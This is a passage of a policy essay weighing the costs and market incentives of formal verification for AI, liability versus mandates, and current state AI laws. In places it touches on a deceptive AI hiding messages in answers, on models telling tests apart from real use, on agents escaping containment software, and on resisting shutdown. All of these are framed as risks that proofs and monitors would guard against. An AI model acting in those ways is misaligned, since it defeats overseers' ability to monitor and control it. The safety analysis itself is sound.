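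Herley blames the bad advice partly on describing the worst case. Users care about the average harm, which is the worst-case harm multiplied by its probability. Advocates of verified AI also tend to describe the worst case. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 justified spending $200 million to cut the risk tenfold. If the chance were only 1 in 10,000, the same cut would be worth $90 million, and refusing to spend $200 million on it would be right. Herley could estimate how likely phishing was to harm a user by counting victims, but nobody has a comparable count for AI catastrophes.

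Herley also doubts that anyone can design worthwhile advice about very rare attacks, because every user has to follow it and few benefit. This doubt applies less to proofs, because a developer can verify a program once for all its users, however many there are.

The paper ends with the hopeful prediction that people will accept security if someone offers them a better bargain. Donaldson's career fits this prediction. After a decade spent mostly on fuzzing, Donaldson returned to large-scale verification in 2026 because AI had made proofs much easier to write.

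### How much of the danger a proof would cover

If a proof misses most of the danger, even a buyer who cares about everyone has good reason to reject it. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will miss most of the danger. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its landing software would run as designed, but proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. He expects guarantees about AI to cover, at best, rough approximations of the world for short periods. Ammann quotes and answers the essay in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

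Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a software testing library used by about a million developers, comes to a similar view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, but a model with even a few billion weights is far too large for existing verification tools. Adding a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

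Ammann agrees that large models' weights are too complex to verify, but replies that guaranteed safe AI instead checks a model's proposed actions against a world model. The world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is never wrong in the dangerous direction. For instance, it might show only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can then compare the predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge.

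This reply is sound in principle, but caution can rule out safe systems. Suppose the machine never actually exceeds 40 degrees. The proof succeeds if the machine becomes dangerous at 60, but if it becomes dangerous at 45, the proof fails and the operator has to shut down a safe machine. Ammann's answer on DNA has the same drawback. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a whole body. Ammann acknowledges that this check would also block some useful gene therapies.

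Ammann suggests stopping a deceptive AI from hiding a message in its answer by requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it. A commenter asked how much economically valuable work an AI could do under such a rule. Nobody in the discussion offered a figure, though the cost of verification includes the value of any work the rule prevents.

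Ammann limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds answered that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas to defend feasibility, then cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and said a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

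The point about monitors is weak, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks that. The charge of shifting between two kinds of danger is more serious. If proofs work only in closed areas, advocates can weigh only the harm prevented there against the cost of the proofs. They can't also count preventing an engineered pandemic that starts with a chatbot's advice. Another commenter thought it was unfair to say "vaporware" less than a year after the framework appeared. That defence has weakened since, because the full gatekeeper was still a research project in 2026.

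Omohundro's defence makes the DNA proposal much more modest. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is far easier to prove because the machine doesn't have to work out whether a sequence is harmful. But the proposal depends on the board to get the biology right, and it does nothing about machines built without the check.

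### How a lower price can create a market failure

Omohundro's version would cost less and cover less, and both changes would affect the buyer's decision. In the $1 trillion example, the developer declines a $200 million proof that is worth $900 million a year to society but only $45 million to itself.

Now suppose critics are right that the proof covers only a tenth of the routes to disaster. It still removes 90 percent of the risk on those routes, but none on the others. Society then gains $90 million a year and the developer $4.5 million. At $200 million, the proof costs more than it is worth even to society, so the developer is right to refuse it.

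Then AI cuts the price to $30 million. Society would now come out $60 million ahead, but the developer's own benefit is still only $4.5 million, so it declines again.

| Share of routes covered | Yearly cost | Gain to society | Gain to the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $200 million | $900 million | $45 million | Market failure |
| One tenth | $200 million | $90 million | $4.5 million | Rational rejection |
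| One tenth | $30 million | $90 million | $4.5 million | Market failure |
| One tenth | $4 million | $90 million | $4.5 million | The developer buys |

The developer says no in the first three rows, for the same private reason each time.

More generally, if the proof covers a share c of the routes, refusing it is a market failure when it costs between $45c million and $900c million a year. At $200 million a year, the proof has to cover at least 22 percent of the routes to be worth its cost to society.

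A falling price can turn a rational rejection into a market failure, as with the 5,000-line component earlier. Dodds's view could have been correct for most clients in 2024 but no longer true for some of them two years later. The gap would be smaller if the developer were richer. At $30 million, the developer would buy the proof if it expected to bear at least a third of the harm.

These figures also assume that blocking one route to disaster doesn't lead anyone to try another. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who is blocked will look for another route. If half of the disasters the proof would have prevented happened by another route instead, society's gain would drop to $45 million. The proof would still be worth buying at $30 million, but not at $50 million.

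### Three ways to tell them apart

A refusal caused by market failure looks the same as a rational one, so telling them apart requires other evidence. One approach is to ask whether a buyer would purchase the proof if they had to pay for all the harm and understood exactly what the proof covered. Full liability removes the externality, and full information removes the lemons problem. If this hypothetical buyer would still refuse, the real buyer's refusal is rational. The question has to assume that rivals would face the same delay, because otherwise even a fully liable developer might skip a worthwhile proof to avoid losing business.

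Because the buyer is imaginary, the answer depends on estimates of cost, coverage and risk. Disagreements about verified AI often come from different estimates. In the example, a critic who thinks the proof covers 10 percent of the routes and an advocate who thinks it covers 50 percent should reach opposite conclusions at $200 million, even if they agree about everything else.

A developer may also have good reason to pass over a proof if the next dollar would do more good in testing, monitoring or security, but the proof can still be worth funding. Suppose that $30 million of extra monitoring would cut the risk on every route by a fifth. That is worth $200 million a year, more than twice as much as the proof, so a developer with only $30 million should choose monitoring. The proof would still be worth $72 million afterwards, so society should want both.

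The proof is worth less when the cheaper method protects against the same failures. If monitoring had already removed four-fifths of the risk on the routes the proof covers, the proof would add only $18 million and no longer be worth $30 million.

The last check is whether organisations that bear their own losses actually buy proofs. If they do, proofs can be worth their cost, and organisations that push similar losses onto others may be neglecting proofs. If they do not, harm to outsiders is probably not why. They can still be wrong, as the American armed services may have been about verified software for their aircraft.

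### Verified software

Before AI, refusing full verification was usually the right choice for ordinary software. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes full verification as practical for little besides a compiler, a microkernel or a landmark theorem. At hundreds of dollars per line, even a fully liable buyer would have turned down most proofs, but at a few dollars per line, the same buyer would want many of them for small, stable components that many programs share. Intel and Amazon, which bear much of the loss from their own failures, bought proofs even at the old prices.

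Most software has no clear specification, and making proofs easier will not change that. Galois spent several years trying to formally specify the PDF format for a DARPA project. Programs that open PDFs try to repair faulty files so that users don't blame the program, and each one does it differently. For most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were valid. The finished specification matched neither what real programs did nor any agreed idea of what they should do. Dodds predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

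A fully liable buyer would decline a proof that a PDF reader is fully correct, because there is no agreed definition of a PDF to prove it against. But the buyer might still want a proof that a malicious file can never make the reader overwrite memory, which doesn't require such a definition. Companies may therefore be right to reject proofs of full correctness but wrong to reject these narrower guarantees.

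The choice between proofs and tests depends on the program. If a program has hardly any tests, its developer should write some before attempting a proof. A proof adds more to a cryptographic library that experts have audited for years, because tests have already found the easy bugs.

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs large language models. The software has an unusually clean specification, because a language model's calculation of the next token is an exact mathematical function. Many customers share the same chips, so a fault could expose one customer's queries to another or cut off the service for everyone. Either failure would lose the AI companies business, so they have a reason to pay for verification. But ARIA is funding Keystone. The companies may doubt that the proof is worth its cost, they may be doing similar work privately, or each may be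 hoping that somebody else will pay.

Free software that everybody uses, such as OpenSSL, is the clearest place to look for a real market failure. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* promotes a £20 million ARIA call for AI-assisted proofs in cybersecurity, and compares the effort society needs with the repair of the world's computers before the year 2000. Public money makes sense here if the proofs cover flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so the choice of what to verify matters a great deal.

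### Controllers and gatekeepers

A controller that limits what an AI agent can do, like the one Amazon sells, passes all three checks for many businesses. The online shop in the earlier example pays for its own bad refunds and can understand a short rule. Monitoring would often catch a bad refund only after the money was gone. A company that refuses a controller like this either is careless or has little to lose.

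The gatekeeper for a power grid is much harder to judge. A fully liable operator would ask what it costs and how many blackouts it would prevent, and nobody has reliable figures for either. ARIA set out to supply some. The stated aim of its call for proposals, reprinted by Funds for Companies, was to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI has "no additional economic value beyond mainstream AI". Researchers in the programme, which Dalrymple launched, are working with industrial partners on AI meant to reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. A drug company loses its own money when a delivery is late, so if it keeps paying for the guarantee after the public funding ends, that will be good evidence that the guarantee is worth having.

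The value of a gatekeeper also depends on how much its backup system could do without it. In a design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still make the situation safe, and it switches to the backup when that stops being true. This is much easier than proving that the AI will always be safe. But if the backup and an ordinary alarm would prevent most of the accidents by themselves, the proof adds protection only against the rest.

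Self-driving cars are a difficult case for advocates. Crashes bring their makers expensive lawsuits and lost trust, so a proof that a car could never hurt anyone would be extremely valuable to them, yet none of them sells a car with one. The externality can't explain this, and neither can ignorance, because these companies employ people who understand formal methods. The most likely reason is that nobody can write such a proof. The grid is easier to verify because engineers have better models of it than of pedestrians, but advocates still have to show that a proof is feasible there.

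### A guarantee about a general model

Nobody can sell a proof that a chatbot will never give harmful advice, so no company has had the chance to reject one. A fully liable, fully informed developer would put any additional money into testing, monitoring and security, as real developers do, though it would probably spend more on them.

It might also pay for research. Suppose $500 million of research had some chance of making the full guarantee in the $1 trillion example possible. If the research succeeded, the guarantee would bring society a net gain of $700 million a year, or $7 billion over ten years, ignoring discounting. The research would be worth funding if its chance of success were above about 7 percent. Someone who shares Hatfield-Dodds's doubts could reasonably put the chance far below that, and would be right to spend the money elsewhere.

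The developer in the example would not fund the research even if success were certain, because it would not use the finished guarantee.

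## Whether a market failure calls for a mandate

If developers buy too little verification, a better outcome is possible in principle. To justify a government mandate, an advocate also has to show that compulsory verification would do more good than harm, and that no lighter remedy would be enough.

### Comparing the market with a real government

In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticised how often economists notice that a real market falls short of an ideal one and conclude that the government should intervene. He called this the "nirvana" approach and argued that the real choice is between institutions that could actually exist. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his essay at length and concludes that a market failure should only be a starting point for discussion.

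Demsetz named three fallacies that this approach encourages, all easy to commit about verified AI. The "grass greener" fallacy would be to assume that regulators will choose the right amount of verification because developers choose too little. The "free lunch" fallacy would be to ignore a mandate's costs, such as inspectors and delayed products. The "people could be different" fallacy would be to expect a developer that cuts corners now to comply with a mandate in good faith, when it could look for the least demanding specification that the regulator will accept.

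In the example of the $1 trillion disaster, an ideal mandate would cost $200 million a year and bring society $900 million in benefits. A real one might rely on a specification that covers only half of the routes to disaster, cost another $50 million to enforce, and delay useful products at a cost of $300 million to their users. Society would pay $550 million for a benefit of $450 million, even though the market failure was genuine. For the mandate to break even, the specification would have to cover 61 percent of the routes.

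This worry is realistic, since the American government spent years evaluating products against the Orange Book, a specification that few customers wanted. But Demsetz's standard applies to defenders of the market too. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz had broken it two years earlier, in a famous article on private property that claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. Clumsy regulation is a good reason to leave developers alone only if they would do less damage without it.

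Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait.

### Liability or rules set in advance

A government can make companies pay for harm afterwards or tell them beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

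Liability has an advantage over a mandate when companies understand the risk better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. AI developers know their own models best. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that detailed rules depend on policymakers identifying the right precautions early, which is hard while best practices are still developing. These points count against a proof mandate, but not decisively, because governments may know more than developers about some dangers, such as who is trying to build a biological weapon, and developers may underestimate the risk.

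Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares regulation with liability when the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is. The regulator has to set one standard for all companies. That standard suits the average company, so it is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability makes each company respond to its own risk, but too weakly if the company might not have to pay for the harm it causes.

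Suppose one developer could cause a $200 billion disaster and another a $1.8 trillion disaster. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing its disaster in a given year, and every $200 million a year it spends on safety cuts that chance tenfold, as in the earlier example. Both could pay for the damage in full, but a court might never hold them liable. The table shows the yearly total of safety spending and expected harm for both developers combined.

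| | Even chance of being liable | One-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $563 million | $690 million |
| One safety standard for both | $598 million | $598 million |
| Liability and the best standard | $536 million | $598 million |

When developers have an even chance of being held liable, combining liability with a safety standard works best. The standard can then drop from $212 million of safety spending to $72 million, which is the right amount for the less dangerous developer, while the threat of a lawsuit pushes the other to spend $203 million. With a one-in-four chance, the threat is too weak to add anything to the standard. A regulator that knew each developer's risk could get the total down to $509 million. Having that knowledge is more realistic in AI than in most industries, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

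Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to favour rules set in advance, since a company has to obey a rule however little it owns. The richest developers could now pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but not for the largest disasters that people fear. A law could instead require developers to buy insurance. Trout favours a narrow version that covers only catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers.

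Ordinary insurers, by contrast, are seeking to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even if they covered it. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, so they mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. They often gave no discount for better security.

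The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also favours rules. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, notes that AI harms tend to be systemic, that their causes are hard to prove, and that some have not happened yet. Courts could compensate by awarding higher damages in the cases that victims win. If a developer will be held liable for a harm h with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. If q is one in four, the damages for a $1 trillion disaster would be $4 trillion, far more than Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion.

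Courts could also charge developers for disasters before they happen. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If ten accidents that each cause $1 billion in damage happen for every $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $100 billion to each award, so that developers would, on average, pay for the disaster in advance. Weil acknowledges that this fails if no near misses come before the disaster.

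Administrative cost is a weak argument against rules when there are so few companies to supervise. Liability seems cheaper for rare accidents, because nobody has to go to court until harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. But Shavell cites estimates that the legal system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. At that rate, a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a fully compensated $1 trillion disaster carries an expected legal cost of $1 billion a year, though very large claims would probably cost less per dollar. Supervising five developers at $20 million each would cost $100 million.

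For catastrophic AI risk, then, developers' inability to pay for the full harm and the difficulty of suing them favour rules, while their superior knowledge is the main argument for liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) still prefers liability and rejects treating lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives, because liability directly addresses the risk that developers impose on others. Shavell's model suggests using both wherever the threat of a lawsuit would have some deterrent effect. Even a good case for rules would not by itself justify requiring proofs, since a rule could require many other precautions.

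### A remedy for each failure

Liability or a tax is the natural remedy for an externality, because either one changes what the developer pays without telling it what to do. If a tax equaled the expected harm, the developer in the $1 trillion example would owe $1 billion a year without verification and $100 million with it, so it would buy the $200 million proof. It could also reduce the risk in some cheaper way. It would not need $1 trillion in assets, because it would pay for the risk each year rather than for the disaster. But officials would have to estimate the risk. If their estimates were a tenth of the true risk, verification would save the developer only $90 million a year in tax, and it would not buy the proof.

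Buyers who cannot judge assurance need disclosure and certification. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory incident reporting, which would give insurers and governments data on which safeguards work. They argue that cyber insurance would work better now if governments had required such reports twenty years earlier. However, even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people.

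A race between developers calls for a rule that binds all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would suffer equally from a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The expected harm therefore doesn't affect either developer's decision about whether to release first. A penalty on only the developer at fault gives it a reason to wait, if the penalty applies before any disaster. The paper's example is a charge for releasing an unsafe system without independent certification, and that certification need not involve a proof.

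Public funding suits tools and specifications that everyone can reuse. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research because rivals can copy it without paying.

Such funding could make a mandate unnecessary. After AI made proofs 20 times cheaper, the verification package in the earlier example cost $105 million, of which $100 million was for the specification, the world model and human review. The developer refused to buy it because it would gain only $45 million. If the government paid for $70 million of reusable specifications and world models, the developer would pay only $35 million and would buy the package voluntarily. Other developers could then use the same work.

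None of these lighter remedies is complete, but an advocate of a mandate has to compare it with a combination of them, not with each one alone. Strict rules of any kind may also drive developers abroad. Weil raises this problem about liability, and it applies equally to a proof mandate.

### Requiring safety without requiring a proof

An AI law could set a maximum chance of serious harm and accept any convincing evidence that a system stays below it, just as a building code can set the load a floor must carry instead of the thickness of its beams. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, would accept a proved limit on the probability of failure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy (2026) proposes statistical tests, borrowed from aircraft certification, that put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without looking inside it.

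This approach lets developers use the cheapest method that works and switch when a better one appears. A law that required proofs might make them spend money on verifying ordinary code when spending it on monitoring would prevent more harm.

However, a very strict safety target can in effect require a proof. Showing by tests alone that a system fails less than once in a billion uses would take billions of trials, so for some components only a proof could show that the target is met.

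Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that laws already call for assurances about AI that behavioural tests cannot provide. That is a good argument for better evidence, but it does not make a proof about a general model possible.

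A law can also require an audit. An auditor can check whether a company assessed its risks and kept its promises, even if nobody can calculate the chance of a disaster. But a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release something dangerous.

### What current laws require

The main American laws on advanced AI come from three states. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York finalised its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Both take effect in January 2027. According to DLA Piper (2026), all three laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports and send the state their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

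Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, an outside auditor must check each large developer every year. The audit covers whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial stake in the developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the law's requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

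None of the three laws requires formal verification. A developer that promised proofs in its framework would have to keep that promise unless it changed the framework. In Illinois, the developer would only have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are also far too small to make anyone buy a $200 million proof. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Victims cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

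The European Union's AI Act goes further in some ways but does not require proofs either. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) lists the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including documented risk management, traceable decisions, "appropriate" robustness and monitoring after release. The developers of the most powerful general models must also test them and reduce serious risks. Levy complains that the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to check it. According to the paper on agent skills, proofs should save companies money under such rules, because a company without one has to assemble its evidence by hand for every audit. If so, the Act might encourage some use of proofs.

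Lawmakers have so far addressed AI safety through disclosure, testing and audits, and the White House Accord has no provision for proofs either.

### When a proof mandate would make sense

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that Tegmark co-founded, has published one of the clearest proposals for a proof mandate. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) grades AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one would need a safety audit, and a system strong in two would need an approved limit on its risk of major harm. A system strong in all three would need a formal verification, certified by national authorities, that it is secure, controllable and robust to malicious use. The proof would have to show that the system never resists being turned off.

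The agents that spent days proving the Navier–Stokes result would probably fall into the strictest class, and nobody can write the required safety proof for them, so the mandate would ban them for now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. *Affirmative safety* (2024) says that regulators can require formal verification of powerful systems, but its example depends on researchers developing a new paradigm.

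A ban might still be right. If a system is worth $10 billion a year and has a 1-in-50 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected harm is $20 billion a year, twice its value, and nobody should release it. That argument depends on how dangerous the system is, and it would be just as strong if developers were eager to buy proofs.

A narrower mandate is easier to defend, such as one covering only the software that keeps an AI agent from reaching the internet or using accounts without permission. A single flaw in that software could let the agent harm people who never dealt with the developer, and ordinary testing could miss a flaw that a capable agent would find. The specification can be fairly short, several developers could share it, and AI has made proofs about this kind of code much easier to produce. *The Singapore Consensus* includes such containment measures among the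 things formal verification could cover. If public money paid for the shared specification, a rule binding every leading developer would cost each of them little, and none would lose business by complying.

That mandate would still work only if the proof ruled out escapes that testing and monitoring miss, and if an inspector could confirm that the developer was running the verified software. Even then, the mandate would not stop an agent from doing harm through the connections it is allowed to use.

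A mandate covering the behaviour of general models would need much greater advances. Somebody would have to write a specification that rules out most catastrophic behaviour and that a useless or dangerous system could not satisfy. The world model would have to be reliable in the situations that matter, without being so conservative that it blocked most useful work. Developers would have to find the proofs quickly enough that the rule did not shut them down. Even then, somebody could run an unverified model in a country without the mandate. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that will not run unproved code, which would work only if every maker of sufficiently powerful chips took part.
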